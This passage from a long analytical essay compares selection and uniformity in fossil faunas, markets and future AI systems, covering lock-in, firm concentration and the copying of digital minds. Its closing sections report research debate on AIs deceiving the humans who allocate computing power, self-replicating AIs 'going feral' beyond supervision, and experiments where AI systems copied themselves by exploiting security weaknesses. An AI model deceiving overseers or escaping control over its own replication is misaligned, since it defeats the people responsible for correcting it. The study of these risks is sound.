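Even here, the evidence that the newcomers caused the extinctions is mixed. *No evidence for niche competition* (2024) did not find support for competitive exclusion as the explanation for the disappearance of a South American sabre-toothed predator, a case biologists have often cited because the animal was much like the sabre-toothed cats of the north. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2025) also gives climate change a larger part in setting off the exchange, and a changing climate could have both helped the immigrants and harmed the residents.

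### The most uniform seas

The closest the fossil record comes to a uniform world is the aftermath of the end-Permian extinction. Al Aswad, Penn and colleagues (2025), in *Physiology and climate change explain unusually high similarity across marine communities*, divided the globe into equal areas and recorded which genera of bivalves and snails lived in each. If there are *N* genera and *C* areas, and *O* counts every case of a genus being present in an area, their simplest measure of similarity is

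$$BC = \frac{O-N}{CN-N}$$

The index is 0 if every genus lives in only one area and 1 if every genus lives everywhere. It rose from 0.25 just before the extinction to 0.63 just after. With 13 areas, that would mean the average genus went from living in four to living in eight or nine. The pattern reached high latitudes too. Zatoń, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2016) found in *Boreal earliest Triassic biotas elucidate globally depauperate hard substrate communities* that the animals living on hard surfaces off East Greenland, mainly small tubeworms, were the same as those in the tropics.

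Al Aswad and colleagues tested two explanations for this increase in uniformity other than a few superior competitors spreading over the world. Genera confined to small areas were more likely to die out, which would leave only widespread ones. But this accounted for only a small part of the change, because the survivors had lived in far fewer places before the extinction than they did afterwards. Most of the change came from survivors expanding into new areas.

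To explain the expansion, they simulated the warming with a model in which an animal can live wherever the water is warm enough and contains enough oxygen. The model includes no competition. Species from cool water lost their habitat and died out, while tropical species that already tolerated heat and low oxygen moved towards the poles. Distant communities became more similar, much as they had in the fossils.

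The simulated communities resembled one another more than the fossil ones did until Al Aswad and colleagues assumed that only 40% of the animal types in each place would leave a fossil. The model shows that a uniform environment can be enough to produce uniform communities, but the disappearance of competitors may also have contributed. Many of the widespread genera declined later as the oceans cooled, which suggests they weren't the best competitors in all conditions.

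### The part of life that is uniform

Every known organism stores its genes in DNA or RNA, builds its proteins from nearly the same set of twenty amino acids, and uses the molecule ATP to carry energy. Almost all also share one genetic code, the table that assigns each three-letter group of DNA to an amino acid. Mushrooms and whales, for example, use the same table despite their very different forms.

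Convergent evolution is unlikely to explain the shared genetic code. In 1998, Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the real code with random alternatives and found that only about one in a million was better at limiting the harm from copying errors. This suggests that selection shaped the code. But there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to reassign the twenty amino acids among the existing codon groups, so trillions of alternatives should be better. Separate origins of life would be unlikely to arrive at the same code, so the shared code is strong evidence of a common ancestor.

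A common ancestor needn't have won a competition. Life might have started only once, with no rivals. Other forms might have died in a disaster, or from a run of bad luck while they were still rare. Or the ancestors of living things might have outcompeted them in an early takeover. No fossils of other biochemistries are known, so we can't currently tell which of these happened.

Kalin Vetsigian, Carl Woese and Nigel Goldenfeld proposed another route to a uniform genetic code in 2006. Early cells probably exchanged genes freely, but a gene is useful only to a cell that reads it in the same way. Cells with the most widely shared code could therefore use genes from the most other cells, and each new user made that code more useful to the rest. These increasing returns could have produced a single code among many lineages, much as rival companies adopted the same browser engine.

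Whatever its origin, the genetic code became hard to change. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that once a cell had many proteins, any change to the code would alter most of them at once and probably kill the cell. The few known exceptions are small, such as the slightly different code in human mitochondria. The uniform core has lasted more than three billion years, yet the organisms built on it have become extremely varied.

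### What distance did for diversity

Much of the variety in the fossil record depended on geographic barriers. Alroy and colleagues note that global diversity was low when most land was joined in the supercontinent Pangaea, even though individual communities stayed fairly balanced. Shanan Peters of the University of Wisconsin–Madison says marine diversity has also been falling for the past few million years, and links the decline to the continents now colliding.

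Slow spread also gives animals time to diverge. New species often form when a population is cut off for many generations, and even successful animals may take thousands of years to cross a continent. The rodents that entered South America had time to split into hundreds of species before any one of them could fill the continent. A program that filled its market within days might leave its descendants far less time to diverge.

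## Do markets converge on a few kinds of firm?

Firms can copy one another much faster than animals can evolve, and a company with a better product can reach a whole continent within a few years. If competition tends to leave only a few efficient types, the effect should be visible in markets. In the mid-twentieth century, several American economists drew on biology to argue that competition does have this effect.

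### The case that only efficient firms survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, thought economists could do without the textbook assumption that firms choose whatever earns the most profit. He argued that managers can't know which choice that is, because each option might turn out well or badly. But firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think their drivers had foresight.

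Economists can predict how an industry will change even if no firm in it adapts. If wages rise, firms that use fewer workers per machine will have lower costs than their rivals and survive more often, so the average firm will come to use fewer workers.

In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that firms that happened to act as profit-maximisers would gain the resources to expand and the rest would lose theirs, so economists could safely treat all firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian had made the weaker claim that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals to succeed, even if none of the firms performs well.

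Alchian also expected survivors to resemble one another because of imitation, which has little to do with efficiency. When managers can't tell why a rival succeeded, they copy what successful firms have in common, such as a customary mark-up or the usual advertising policy, so these habits spread whether or not they helped.

Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the scores are level again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, if they left the game to their heirs, around ten. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by chance, and we can't judge whether it did without knowing how many firms started out with it.

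### What selection among firms requires

Sidney Winter, another American economist, tested Friedman's argument with formal models in his 1964 dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Tokumaru explains the main ones in *Innovation and Organization*.

A firm keeps a rule of action from year to year, such as a way of setting prices, but its profits depend on the actions that rule produces. Suppose one bakery works out each morning how many loaves will earn the most, and another always bakes 500. As long as the best number is 500, both earn the same and competition favours neither. The second bakery loses money only when demand changes, and it closes only if the change lasts long enough.

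A steady stream of badly run new firms can also keep a poor type common. A firm that is the most profitable in its industry while small may push up the price of its materials as it expands, and lose its advantage. In a 1986 simulation by the economist Ulrich Witt, profit-maximising firms earned the most but were less likely to survive than firms following simpler rules, because they kept too little spare capacity for unexpected changes in demand.

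Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found conditions under which Friedman was partly right. In their model, firms grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If two owners are equally patient, a firm that consistently earns the higher return drives the other out, as long as the less profitable firm has no increasing returns. But a firm with a lower return can win if its owner is more patient, because survival depends on the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor. A firm that turns $1 into $1.10 each year, with a discount factor of 0.95, scores 1.045. One that turns $1 into $1.08, with a discount factor of 0.97, scores about 1.048 and eventually takes over, because its owner reinvests more.

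Even when only profit-maximisers remain, the market may never settle, because prices shift as firms grow, changing which firm is ahead. Friedman's case is weaker still when firms can raise outside money, as most large firms do. Blume and Easley give examples in which investors with mistaken beliefs grow richer and keep funding badly run firms indefinitely.

Selection can also be too slow to matter. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes models, fitted to evidence from real industries, in which competition took a very long time to sort organisations. Weaker strategies that gained a large enough foothold early on were often never replaced.

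### When each adopter attracts the next

An early lead matters most when there are increasing returns. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can then decide which of two technologies takes over a market.

Suppose that buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A by 10 units of value and half prefer B by 10, and they arrive in random order. Each earlier adopter makes a technology worth 1 unit more to everyone, perhaps because its makers learn from experience. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers who have already adopted each, the values are:

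| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | $10 + n_A$ | $n_B$ |
| Prefers B | $n_A$ | $10 + n_B$ |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. If the lead reaches 11, however, the next buyer who prefers B gets 1 unit more from A and chooses it. This lengthens the lead, and every later buyer chooses A as well. The same happens in reverse if B gets 11 ahead. (At a lead of exactly 10, assume that an indifferent buyer follows their own taste.)

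As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, the lead is a random walk between two absorbing barriers, so it is certain to hit one of them. Here this takes 121 buyers on average. If A's lead is *d*, its chance of winning is

$$P(A) = \frac{d + 11}{22}$$

At the start, technology A has a 50% chance of taking over, and this rises to 73% once A is five ahead. An economist who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

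The better one does not always win. Suppose B gains 2 units from each adopter and A still gains 1, so that in a large market everyone would be better off with B. A still takes over in about 0.5% of cases. If buyers' tastes differ by only 2 units instead of 10, a few early choices can decide which one wins, and A takes over in 20% of cases.

Lock-in also makes small corrections ineffective. If A leads by 100 in the original example, a subsidy for B would have to exceed 90 units per buyer before anyone chose B. An earlier version of the paper, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), warns that a subsidy large enough to revive the loser might drive out the winner instead.

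The result reverses if each adopter makes a technology worth 1 unit less, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best sites for dams. Whenever A gets more than 10 ahead, even buyers who prefer A choose B. The lead can never grow beyond 11, so the market shares approach one half each. The two cases differ only in whether a technology gains or loses by being rare, which also decided the outcome for replicators with a growth exponent below or above 1.

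Between these extremes, the benefit of having more adopters may level off. If it stops growing at 10 units in the original example, nobody has a reason to choose against their own taste, and both technologies last. Lock-in therefore requires increasing returns that outgrow the differences between buyers.

### The typewriter keyboard and other disputed cases

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that accidents of history had locked typists into an inferior layout. Arthur's 1983 paper repeats a report that a rival layout, Dvorak, was 35% faster.

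Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments and the history of early competition between keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Three ergonomic studies they discuss estimated Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, which is a small gain for having to learn to type again.

QWERTY doesn't seem to have been an accident either. The first typewriters jammed when a typist struck two neighbouring metal bars in succession. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report a test with Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. Letters on neighbouring bars occurred together 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak, and an alphabetical layout did even worse. They conclude that the inventors deliberately found a near-optimal design for the machine.

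This undermines the story that chance picked QWERTY, but it does little to explain why typists kept it. Other designs replaced the jamming mechanism in the early twentieth century, but the QWERTY keyboard remained. Galbraith and Kay think something other than lock-in may explain this. But Arthur had already suggested that, in the most common real cases, people adopt a technology for good reasons and are stuck with it when conditions change. On that reading, QWERTY is an example of lock-in that does little harm.

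Arthur's other examples are harder to test. He suggests that petrol cars pulled ahead of steam cars between 1896 and 1898 because one or two petrol models were temporarily better, and that steam might have won if it had been developed equally. Nobody can rerun the history of the car industry to check this, as Lenski's team could with bacteria by thawing old samples.

Some technologies shared a market for decades. Until the 1920s cotton manufacturers used both ring spindles, which needed a narrow range of cotton grades, and spinning mules, which were less efficient but could handle more grades. Mills had access to different grades of cotton, so each machine had a niche.

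### From more than 250 car makers to fewer than ten

The same logic can apply to companies. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, a company that gets ahead by chance or clever strategy may gain further advantages and come to dominate, even if it wasn't the best. In one such contest, the number of American car makers fell from more than 250 in 1909 to fewer than ten by 1941, while the industry's output grew about thirtyfold.

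The economist Steven Klepper argued that such shakeouts happen because large firms recover the cost of improvements sooner. Suppose a new machine costs $1 million and saves $10 per car. A firm making 200,000 cars a year recovers the money in six months, while a firm making 5,000 would need twenty years. Large firms therefore improve faster, their costs fall, and falling prices push out small rivals. Firms that entered early had time to grow before this happened, and late entrants seldom caught up.

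Size did not favour one kind of car in the same way. In the early 1920s Ford made more than half of all American cars, most of them Model Ts. General Motors overtook it later in the decade with several brands at different prices and frequent changes of model. The number of separately owned carmakers fell steeply, but General Motors sold more kinds of car than Ford.

### Gaps that competition leaves open

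Chad Syverson's 2011 survey of research on productivity found that firms making the same thing differ widely in efficiency. If selection among them were fast and thorough, they should be about equally efficient. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile for productivity typically makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same labour, machinery and materials. The gaps tend to persist from year to year, so they aren't simply luck.

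Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found in 2009 that the equivalent ratio in China and India was about five to one. They estimated that if both countries distributed capital and labour among firms as efficiently as the United States did, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Subsidies, restrictions and poor access to credit can keep unproductive firms in business and stop productive ones from growing.

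Part of the measured productivity gap between factories may come from prices. Researchers often know a factory's sales but not how many items it sold, so a factory that charges more can look more productive. Syverson avoided much of this problem by studying ready-mixed concrete, which is nearly identical everywhere and too perishable to ship far. In areas with dense construction, where customers could easily switch between plants, productivity was higher on average and varied less. Competition removed the least productive plants there, while elsewhere such plants could survive because competitors were too far away.

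These gaps are evidence that selection among firms is weak, and weaker in some places than in others, but they are poor evidence of valuable variety. If two concrete plants differ because one is badly managed, that difference is not worth preserving.

Firm sizes also follow a persistent pattern. Robert Axtell showed in 2001 that the number of American firms with at least a given number of employees is roughly inversely proportional to that number, so about a tenth as many firms have more than 1,000 employees as have more than 100. Economists can reproduce this pattern in models where firms' growth rates are random and unrelated to their size, provided that small firms keep entering. If being large generally made firms grow ever faster, the biggest would become too large to fit the pattern. That happens in some industries, as it did with cars, but the economy as a whole has kept a mix of very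 large and very small firms.

### How much variety can a market pay for?

Firms also have a reason to differ from their rivals. If two firms sell identical products, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so they keep undercutting each other until neither makes a profit. A firm that suits some customers better than its rival does can charge them more.

Competition doesn't always lead to variety. In Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, two sellers on a street, whose prices are equal and fixed, both end up in the middle, where each is within reach of the most customers. Later economists showed that the sellers may prefer to move apart when they can compete on price. Political parties are a common example of the fixed-price case because they don't charge for votes.

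Steven Salop's 1979 model gives a formula for the number of firms. Customers have tastes spread evenly around a circle, and *n* firms sit at equal distances along it. Each firm can charge *t*/*n* more than the cost of serving a customer, where *t* measures how much customers dislike a product that doesn't match their taste. If there are *L* customers, each firm serves *L*/*n* of them. New firms enter until this income only just covers the fixed cost *F* of being in business, so

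$$\frac{t}{n}\cdot\frac{L}{n} = F \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = \sqrt{\frac{tL}{F}}$$

With a million customers, a *t* of $100 and a fixed cost of $1 million, the market supports ten firms. It supports five if the fixed cost rises to $4 million, and ten again if the number of customers also quadruples. If customers hardly care about the differences, so that *t* is $1, the market supports only one.

The formula treats the fixed cost as given. John Sutton pointed out in 1991 that in some industries firms choose it, by spending more on research or advertising to attract customers from their rivals. A bigger market makes it worth spending more, so *F* rises with *L*. Such an industry can grow very large and still have room for only a few leading firms.

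Many American industries have become more concentrated since the 1980s. David Autor and colleagues reported in 2020 that the four largest firms in the average manufacturing industry made 38% of its sales in 1982 and 43% in 2012. Concentration rose in retailing and services too. Autor and colleagues attributed much of the change to "superstar" firms, which are unusually productive and gain share when customers can compare sellers more easily.

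Economists still dispute what this means for customers. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that while national concentration rose, concentration within local areas tended to fall. When a national chain opens a branch in a town, the country has fewer independent retailers but the town may have one more shop. Residents can therefore have more choice even as the shops in every town become the same. Something similar happened when the mammals of North and South America met.

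### AI developers

The leading developers of AI models fit Sutton's description well. Training a model is a fixed cost, because the developer pays it once however many people use the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises about 33-fold in four years. By Salop's formula, this would cut the number of developers the market can support almost sixfold unless customers' spending also grew. Customers' spending has grown very fast, but developers have put the money into still larger models.

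Other evidence suggests that the market hasn't locked in early. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32% and Google's to 20%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. But a market in Arthur's locked-in state doesn't change leaders within two years. Many business customers reach models through similar interfaces and can switch by changing a few lines of code, so they gain little from choosing the model most others use.

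AI models became closer in quality over the same period. Stanford University's AI Index compared scores on a public website where users vote for the better of two answers. Between early 2024 and early 2025, the gap between the best and the tenth-best model shrank from 11.9% to 5.4%. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, shrank from 8% to 1.7%. The votes are on short conversations, and the gaps may be wider on long and difficult tasks.

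In Chesson's theory, only a difference in niche protects competitors, so a small gap between them is not enough to preserve diversity. If several developers sell nearly interchangeable models, customers will choose on price, and the developers will lose the income that should pay for their next training runs. Close competition could therefore reduce the number of developers, as it did in the car industry.

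Followers may escape this by spending less. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A developer that accepts being some months behind can learn from what the leaders have published and train its models for less. Two kinds of firm would then survive, one at the frontier and one behind it, as long as enough customers were content with the followers' models. The followers would still depend on the leaders' published work.

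### Does having few firms mean having few kinds?

The number of firms and the number of kinds can change independently. General Motors sold several kinds of car under one owner. An industry can also have hundreds of companies that all use one standard. The economic-history article *path dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use them. The managers Alchian describes, who imitate other firms, would also make an industry uniform without any firm closing.

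Lock-in removes variety only if the advantage of being large or popular keeps growing until it outweighs the differences between customers, and one supplier can reach all of them. In cotton spinning the advantage did not grow that far, and no concrete supplier can reach every customer. A general-purpose AI model is unusual because it might meet both conditions. Developers can deliver it anywhere at once, and one model can already serve customers with very different tasks, so a specialist model has to be enough better at its task to cover the cost of training it.

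Adapting an existing model costs much less than building a specialised one from scratch, and most models on Hugging Face are adaptations. The most likely outcome is therefore a few expensive base models, each with many adaptations. Customers would see plenty of variety, but the owner of a base model could change or withdraw a whole family of products by changing that model, much as Microsoft retired Internet Explorer with a single decision. The adaptations would also inherit the base model's flaws.

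## How would perfect copying and deliberate design change selection?

Firms, bacteria and clams change as they grow or reproduce, and none can make an exact copy of itself on demand. The owner of a digital mind could copy it exactly within minutes and rewrite any part of it on purpose. Some of these abilities would destroy variety faster than nature does, and others would create it faster.

### Copying speed

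Selection works generation by generation, so it is faster in calendar time when generations are shorter. Suppose two types of digital mind start in equal numbers, and one doubles every 10 days while the other doubles every 11. After a year the first has doubled 36.5 times and the second 33.2 times, so a regulator who reviewed the market annually would see an even split become a ratio of ten to one in favour of the first. Humans who doubled their numbers every 25 years would take about 900 years to double 36.5 times. Hendrycks expects several AI generations to fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime.

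No population could keep doubling at this rate, because 36.5 doublings multiply it by almost a hundred billion. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of time, while copies multiply exponentially. Machines would soon run out, and a type's doubling time would then depend on how quickly each copy could pay for another machine. If a machine costs $10,000, a type whose copies each make a profit of $1,000 a day doubles every ten days, and one whose copies make $909 doubles every eleven. This 9% gap in profit would lead to the same ratio of ten to one within a year, even if both types could copy themselves instantly.

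### Copying errors

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a replicator must copy itself to avoid disappearing among its own mutants. Suppose a sequence of *L* units copies at rate *a*, its mutants copy at a lower rate *b*, and each unit has a probability *q* of going wrong. A copy is perfect with probability $(1-q)^L$, so the original sequence persists only if

$$a(1-q)^L > b, \qquad\text{or, for small } q,\qquad L < \frac{\ln(a/b)}{q}$$

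This limit is the error threshold. If the original copies twice as fast as its mutants and one unit in 10,000 is miscopied, selection can maintain a sequence of at most about 6,900 units. Many RNA viruses have genomes of roughly this length. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one error in ten billion units for organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants, in *The Selfish Machine?*. At that rate the limit rises to 6.9 billion units, about twice the length of the human genome.

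Computers can avoid the limit by comparing each copy with the original and discarding any that differ. Even comparing 256-bit digital fingerprints would miss a random error only about once in 10⁷⁷ faulty copies. The length of a digital mind would therefore be limited only by how much storage its owner could afford.

But copying errors also supply the new variants on which selection acts. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) uses Price's equation to show that, without mutation, average fitness can only rise, and it stops rising when only the fittest of the original types remain. Those types may be far from the best possible. In Lenski's flasks, new mutants were still taking over after 80,000 generations.

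Exact copying can also change which type wins. Suppose one design works very well but only if every part is exactly right, while another works less well but tolerates changes. Biologists picture these as a tall, narrow peak and a low, broad one. Harris gives a formula for the growth rate that a population on such a peak eventually reaches:

$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}$$

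Here $f_{\max}$ is the fitness at the top of the peak, *d* is the number of traits that mutation can alter (two in this example), and *ν* is the square of the ratio of a typical mutation's size to the peak's width.

| | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness at the top | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| *ν* when copying is inexact | 1 | 0.01 |
| Growth rate when copying is inexact | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Growth rate when copying is exact | 2.0 | 1.5 |

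With inexact copying, the broad type wins because most descendants of the narrow type mutate off its peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest. With exact copying, *ν* is zero and the narrow type wins. Digital minds might therefore evolve into highly tuned designs that small changes would ruin, and a population of exact copies would contain no close variants to replace them.

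### Where new variants would come from

New types could still appear under exact copying, because minds keep changing through learning, enhancement and the exchange of parts, as Bostrom argued about dangerous preferences. Later generations inherit these changes if the owner copies the most successful experienced mind. If the owner always copies a saved original, the changes are lost and the type stays fixed. Competition would often favour copying the experienced mind, because training each copy from the start takes time and money.

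Owners or minds that disliked such drift could slow it. Bostrom suggests that an upload about to enhance itself might appoint an unmodified copy as overseer, with the power to undo any change it judged to be for the worse.

Hendrycks thinks an agent might deliberately make slightly different offspring, because a mixed population is harder to wipe out. But a varied lineage can die out before it benefits from this protection. Suppose a lineage of varied minds grows 1% less each day than a lineage of clones, and an attack that kills every clone comes after 1,000 days. By then the clones are about 23,000 times as common. If the two lineages share fewer than about 23,000 machines, the varied one has probably died out before the attack.

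### Design and imitation

Natural mutation produces variants close to what already exists, and every intermediate form has to survive. This is why only one of Lenski's twelve populations evolved the ability to eat citrate in thirty years. A designer can change a hundred parts at once and throw away prototypes that fail. There are also far more possible designs to search. Harris calculates that the number of different programs that would fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

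He then models selection among AIs that design their own successors. Each program writes new programs, humans decide how much computing power each one gets, and no line ever returns to an earlier design. Fitness need not rise, because a program could keep designing successors worse than itself. It does rise to the highest level that any line can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only copies itself.

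Once designers find the best possible program, locked copies of it, which reproduce exactly, outgrow them because some of every designer's offspring are locked and no longer add to the designer line. Suppose the best program leaves 2 copies per generation and a tenth of every designer's offspring are locked. Even if every designer had maximum fitness, their line would grow 1.8-fold per generation, while locked copies of the best program would grow 2-fold. After fifty generations the locked copies would have gained on the designers by a factor of about 194. Harris proves that locked programs eventually make up almost the whole population.

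This result is about levels of fitness, so several different programs could survive if they were exactly equally fit. Harris's model leaves out interaction between AIs, so no type can gain by being rare. It extends the example of the server with two fixed versions to programs that can redesign themselves, but not to a market with several niches. If fitness has no upper limit, poor designs can keep making up a large part of the population, because a very fit new program may outgrow all earlier ones even though most of its own offspring are poor designs.

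A replicator can also copy a rival's design without descending from that rival. According to the news site Stuff, the biologist Viktor Müller and his colleagues argue that a language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive, then find the code for them and add it to itself. Developers already train one model to reproduce another's outputs, a method called distillation, and combine the weights of related models.

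Boudry and Friederich point out that sharing improvements between lineages tangles the family tree and weakens natural selection between them. A developer who can copy a rival's improvement need not go out of business, so imitation can preserve lineages while making their designs alike. Suppose ten developers each make two improvements a month, and rivals take six months to copy each one. At any moment, each developer has twelve improvements that no rival has. If copying takes only a week, the average falls to about half an improvement. The difference between designs depends on how fast developers invent and how long copying takes, not on how much total progress they have made.

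Imitation works less well when the parts of a design depend on one another. A change that helps in one architecture may do nothing in another, just as the effects of mutations in Lenski's bacteria depended on earlier mutations.

### Minds made of standard parts

Bostrom takes the sharing of parts to its extreme in a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers". Uploads learn to separate a mind's functions into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that seldom needs arithmetic can then hire an arithmetic module when it does its accounts, a language module when it needs one, and eventually an executive module to manage its affairs. More efficient competitors gradually replace uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. This could end in what he calls an uninhabited society, in which nothing is conscious.

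If a mathematics module must match a particular language module, and both must match the executive module, the most efficient unit may still be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this once engineers can copy modules at will and connect them at high speed. He refers to the economic literature on the size of firms, which deals with a similar choice. A company makes a part itself when finding a supplier, agreeing a price and checking the work would cost more than outsourcing would save. Easy and reliable dealings between minds would therefore favour outsourcing.

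A market of this kind could look varied. If a mind needs ten functions and can choose among three suppliers for each, there are 59,049 possible minds but only 30 kinds of module. A diversity measure that discounts similar types would therefore give a value much lower than the number of combinations. If each supplier had an equal share, a flaw in one arithmetic module would affect a third of all minds. Selection would act mainly on modules, and minds would be temporary combinations of them.

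### A few people, copied many times

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson forecast that most workers in an economy of uploaded human minds would be copies of fewer than about a thousand people.

Suppose running any upload costs $1 an hour, and that copies of Ann complete 102 tasks an hour while copies of Ben complete 100. Ann's copies keep entering the market until the price of a task falls to 1/102 of a dollar, at which they just cover their costs. Ben's copies then earn about 98 cents an hour and cannot pay for their machines. The price plays the role of the nutrient in Tilman's theory, and the worker who can survive on the lowest price wins. If Ann and Ben were human, Ben would keep his job because Ann could work only a limited number of hours a day.

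By this reasoning, the number of originals cannot greatly exceed the number of distinct jobs, and it may be smaller, since one person could be the best starting point for several. Hanson's forecast also assumes that competition drives pay down to the cost of running a copy. There would be more originals if customers liked dealing with different people, and there could be many more if laws limited copying. Copies trained for different jobs would differ in skills and habits, though they might keep the same temperament and blind spots.

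Copies of one person might cooperate more closely than any family. In biology, a gene for self-sacrifice can spread if

$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the one who makes the sacrifice, *b* is the benefit to relatives, and *r* is how closely related they are. For full siblings *r* is one half, so giving up one life pays only if it saves more than two siblings. For exact copies *r* is 1, and saving two is enough.

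The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies so committed to common aims that each member would accept deletion when it helped the group. Such a group could devote fewer resources to guarding against its own members, bargaining with them or rewarding them. Copies with identical code would still be rivals if they were selfish, so this loyalty would require goals that refer to the group.

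An animal's cells come close to this arrangement. They share one genome, specialise in hundreds of ways and often die to benefit the body. Cancer begins when copying errors lead some cells to multiply and harm the rest. Exact copying would remove that cause of conflict, but learning could still change a copy's goals. If superorganisms won, there would be few lineages and few sets of goals, but each group might contain many kinds of specialists.

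### Breeding or natural selection?

The arguments so far assume that minds, or modules, compete to be copied. Boudry and Friederich object that humans still decide which AI systems get copied, so AI development resembles the domestication of animals. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became gentle as a result. This process involved variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. They say Hendrycks shows that AI meets these broad conditions, but then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing what gets copied.

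They think domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and armies may select AIs for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could become selfish and dangerous. But they think that AIs able to plan their own successors would probably choose with foresight too, so selection might not be blind even without human control.

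Hendrycks anticipates this objection and argues that breeders compete too. A company usually selects whichever AI keeps it ahead of its rivals, and if it refuses to build a ruthless AI, somebody else may build one and win. People may also come to depend on a system before they discover its faults. He therefore sees little difference between natural and artificial selection in a competitive industry.

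Boudry and Friederich point to commercial aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. In these examples competition rewarded safety, but it can do so only where the people choosing can observe how safe the options are. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to inspect and has a much wider range of uses. In Harris's model, if an AI gains fitness by deceiving the humans who allocate computing power, as well as through its real ability, selection increases both ability and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement.

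The dispute continued in 2026. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates the "breeder" setting of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry with domestication and their "ecosystem" setting with going feral. In his view, AI developers already practise domestication when they use evolutionary methods such as repeatedly varying prompts and keeping the best. Müller and colleagues answer that breeding can still go wrong, because testers see only how a system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

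Boudry also replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders, too, judged by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for a mind with a million copies, because a fault that appears once in a million days of use would appear among the copies about once a day, but almost never in one dog's lifetime.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security weaknesses. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that they make uncontrolled evolution possible. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports the team's warning that any imperfect control over reproduction will select for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents,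 but doubts that one type of feral AI would win a total victory, because parasites seldom wipe out their hosts and evolutionary arms races seldom have a permanent winner.

Human control would preserve variety only where customers wanted it. Banana exporters want uniform fruit that ripens on schedule, and growers propagate the plants from cuttings, so nearly all exported bananas belong to one group of near-identical clones, the Cavendish. Its predecessor, the Gros Michel, was just as uniform, and a fungal disease ended most of its commercial production by the 1960s. If customers mostly wanted the same thing from AI, domestication could make AI systems similarly uniform and vulnerable to a shared weakness.

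Humans and AIs might also stop being separate competitors. Paul Rainey, whose *Pseudomonas* bacteria diversified within days in still flasks, and Michael Hochberg have suggested that humans and AIs could one day form a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls the idea speculative and compares it to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. If so, selection would act on human-AI partnerships, and one partnership could replace others because of its human half, its AI half or how well the two fitted together.

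### Distance without drift

Geographic barriers helped to produce the variety in the fossil record because separated populations accumulated different mutations. Exact copies would not diverge in this way, so colonies around two distant stars could run the same mind for a million years and remain as similar as when they separated.

Bostrom proposes that a singleton could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on to all descendants. The colonists would also have to check their offspring more strictly as technology improved. If the checks never became stricter, a 0.1% risk of a change of loyalty in each generation would give a line of descent a 63% chance of at least one change in a thousand generations. If the risk started at 1% and halved each generation, the total risk would stay below 2% forever.

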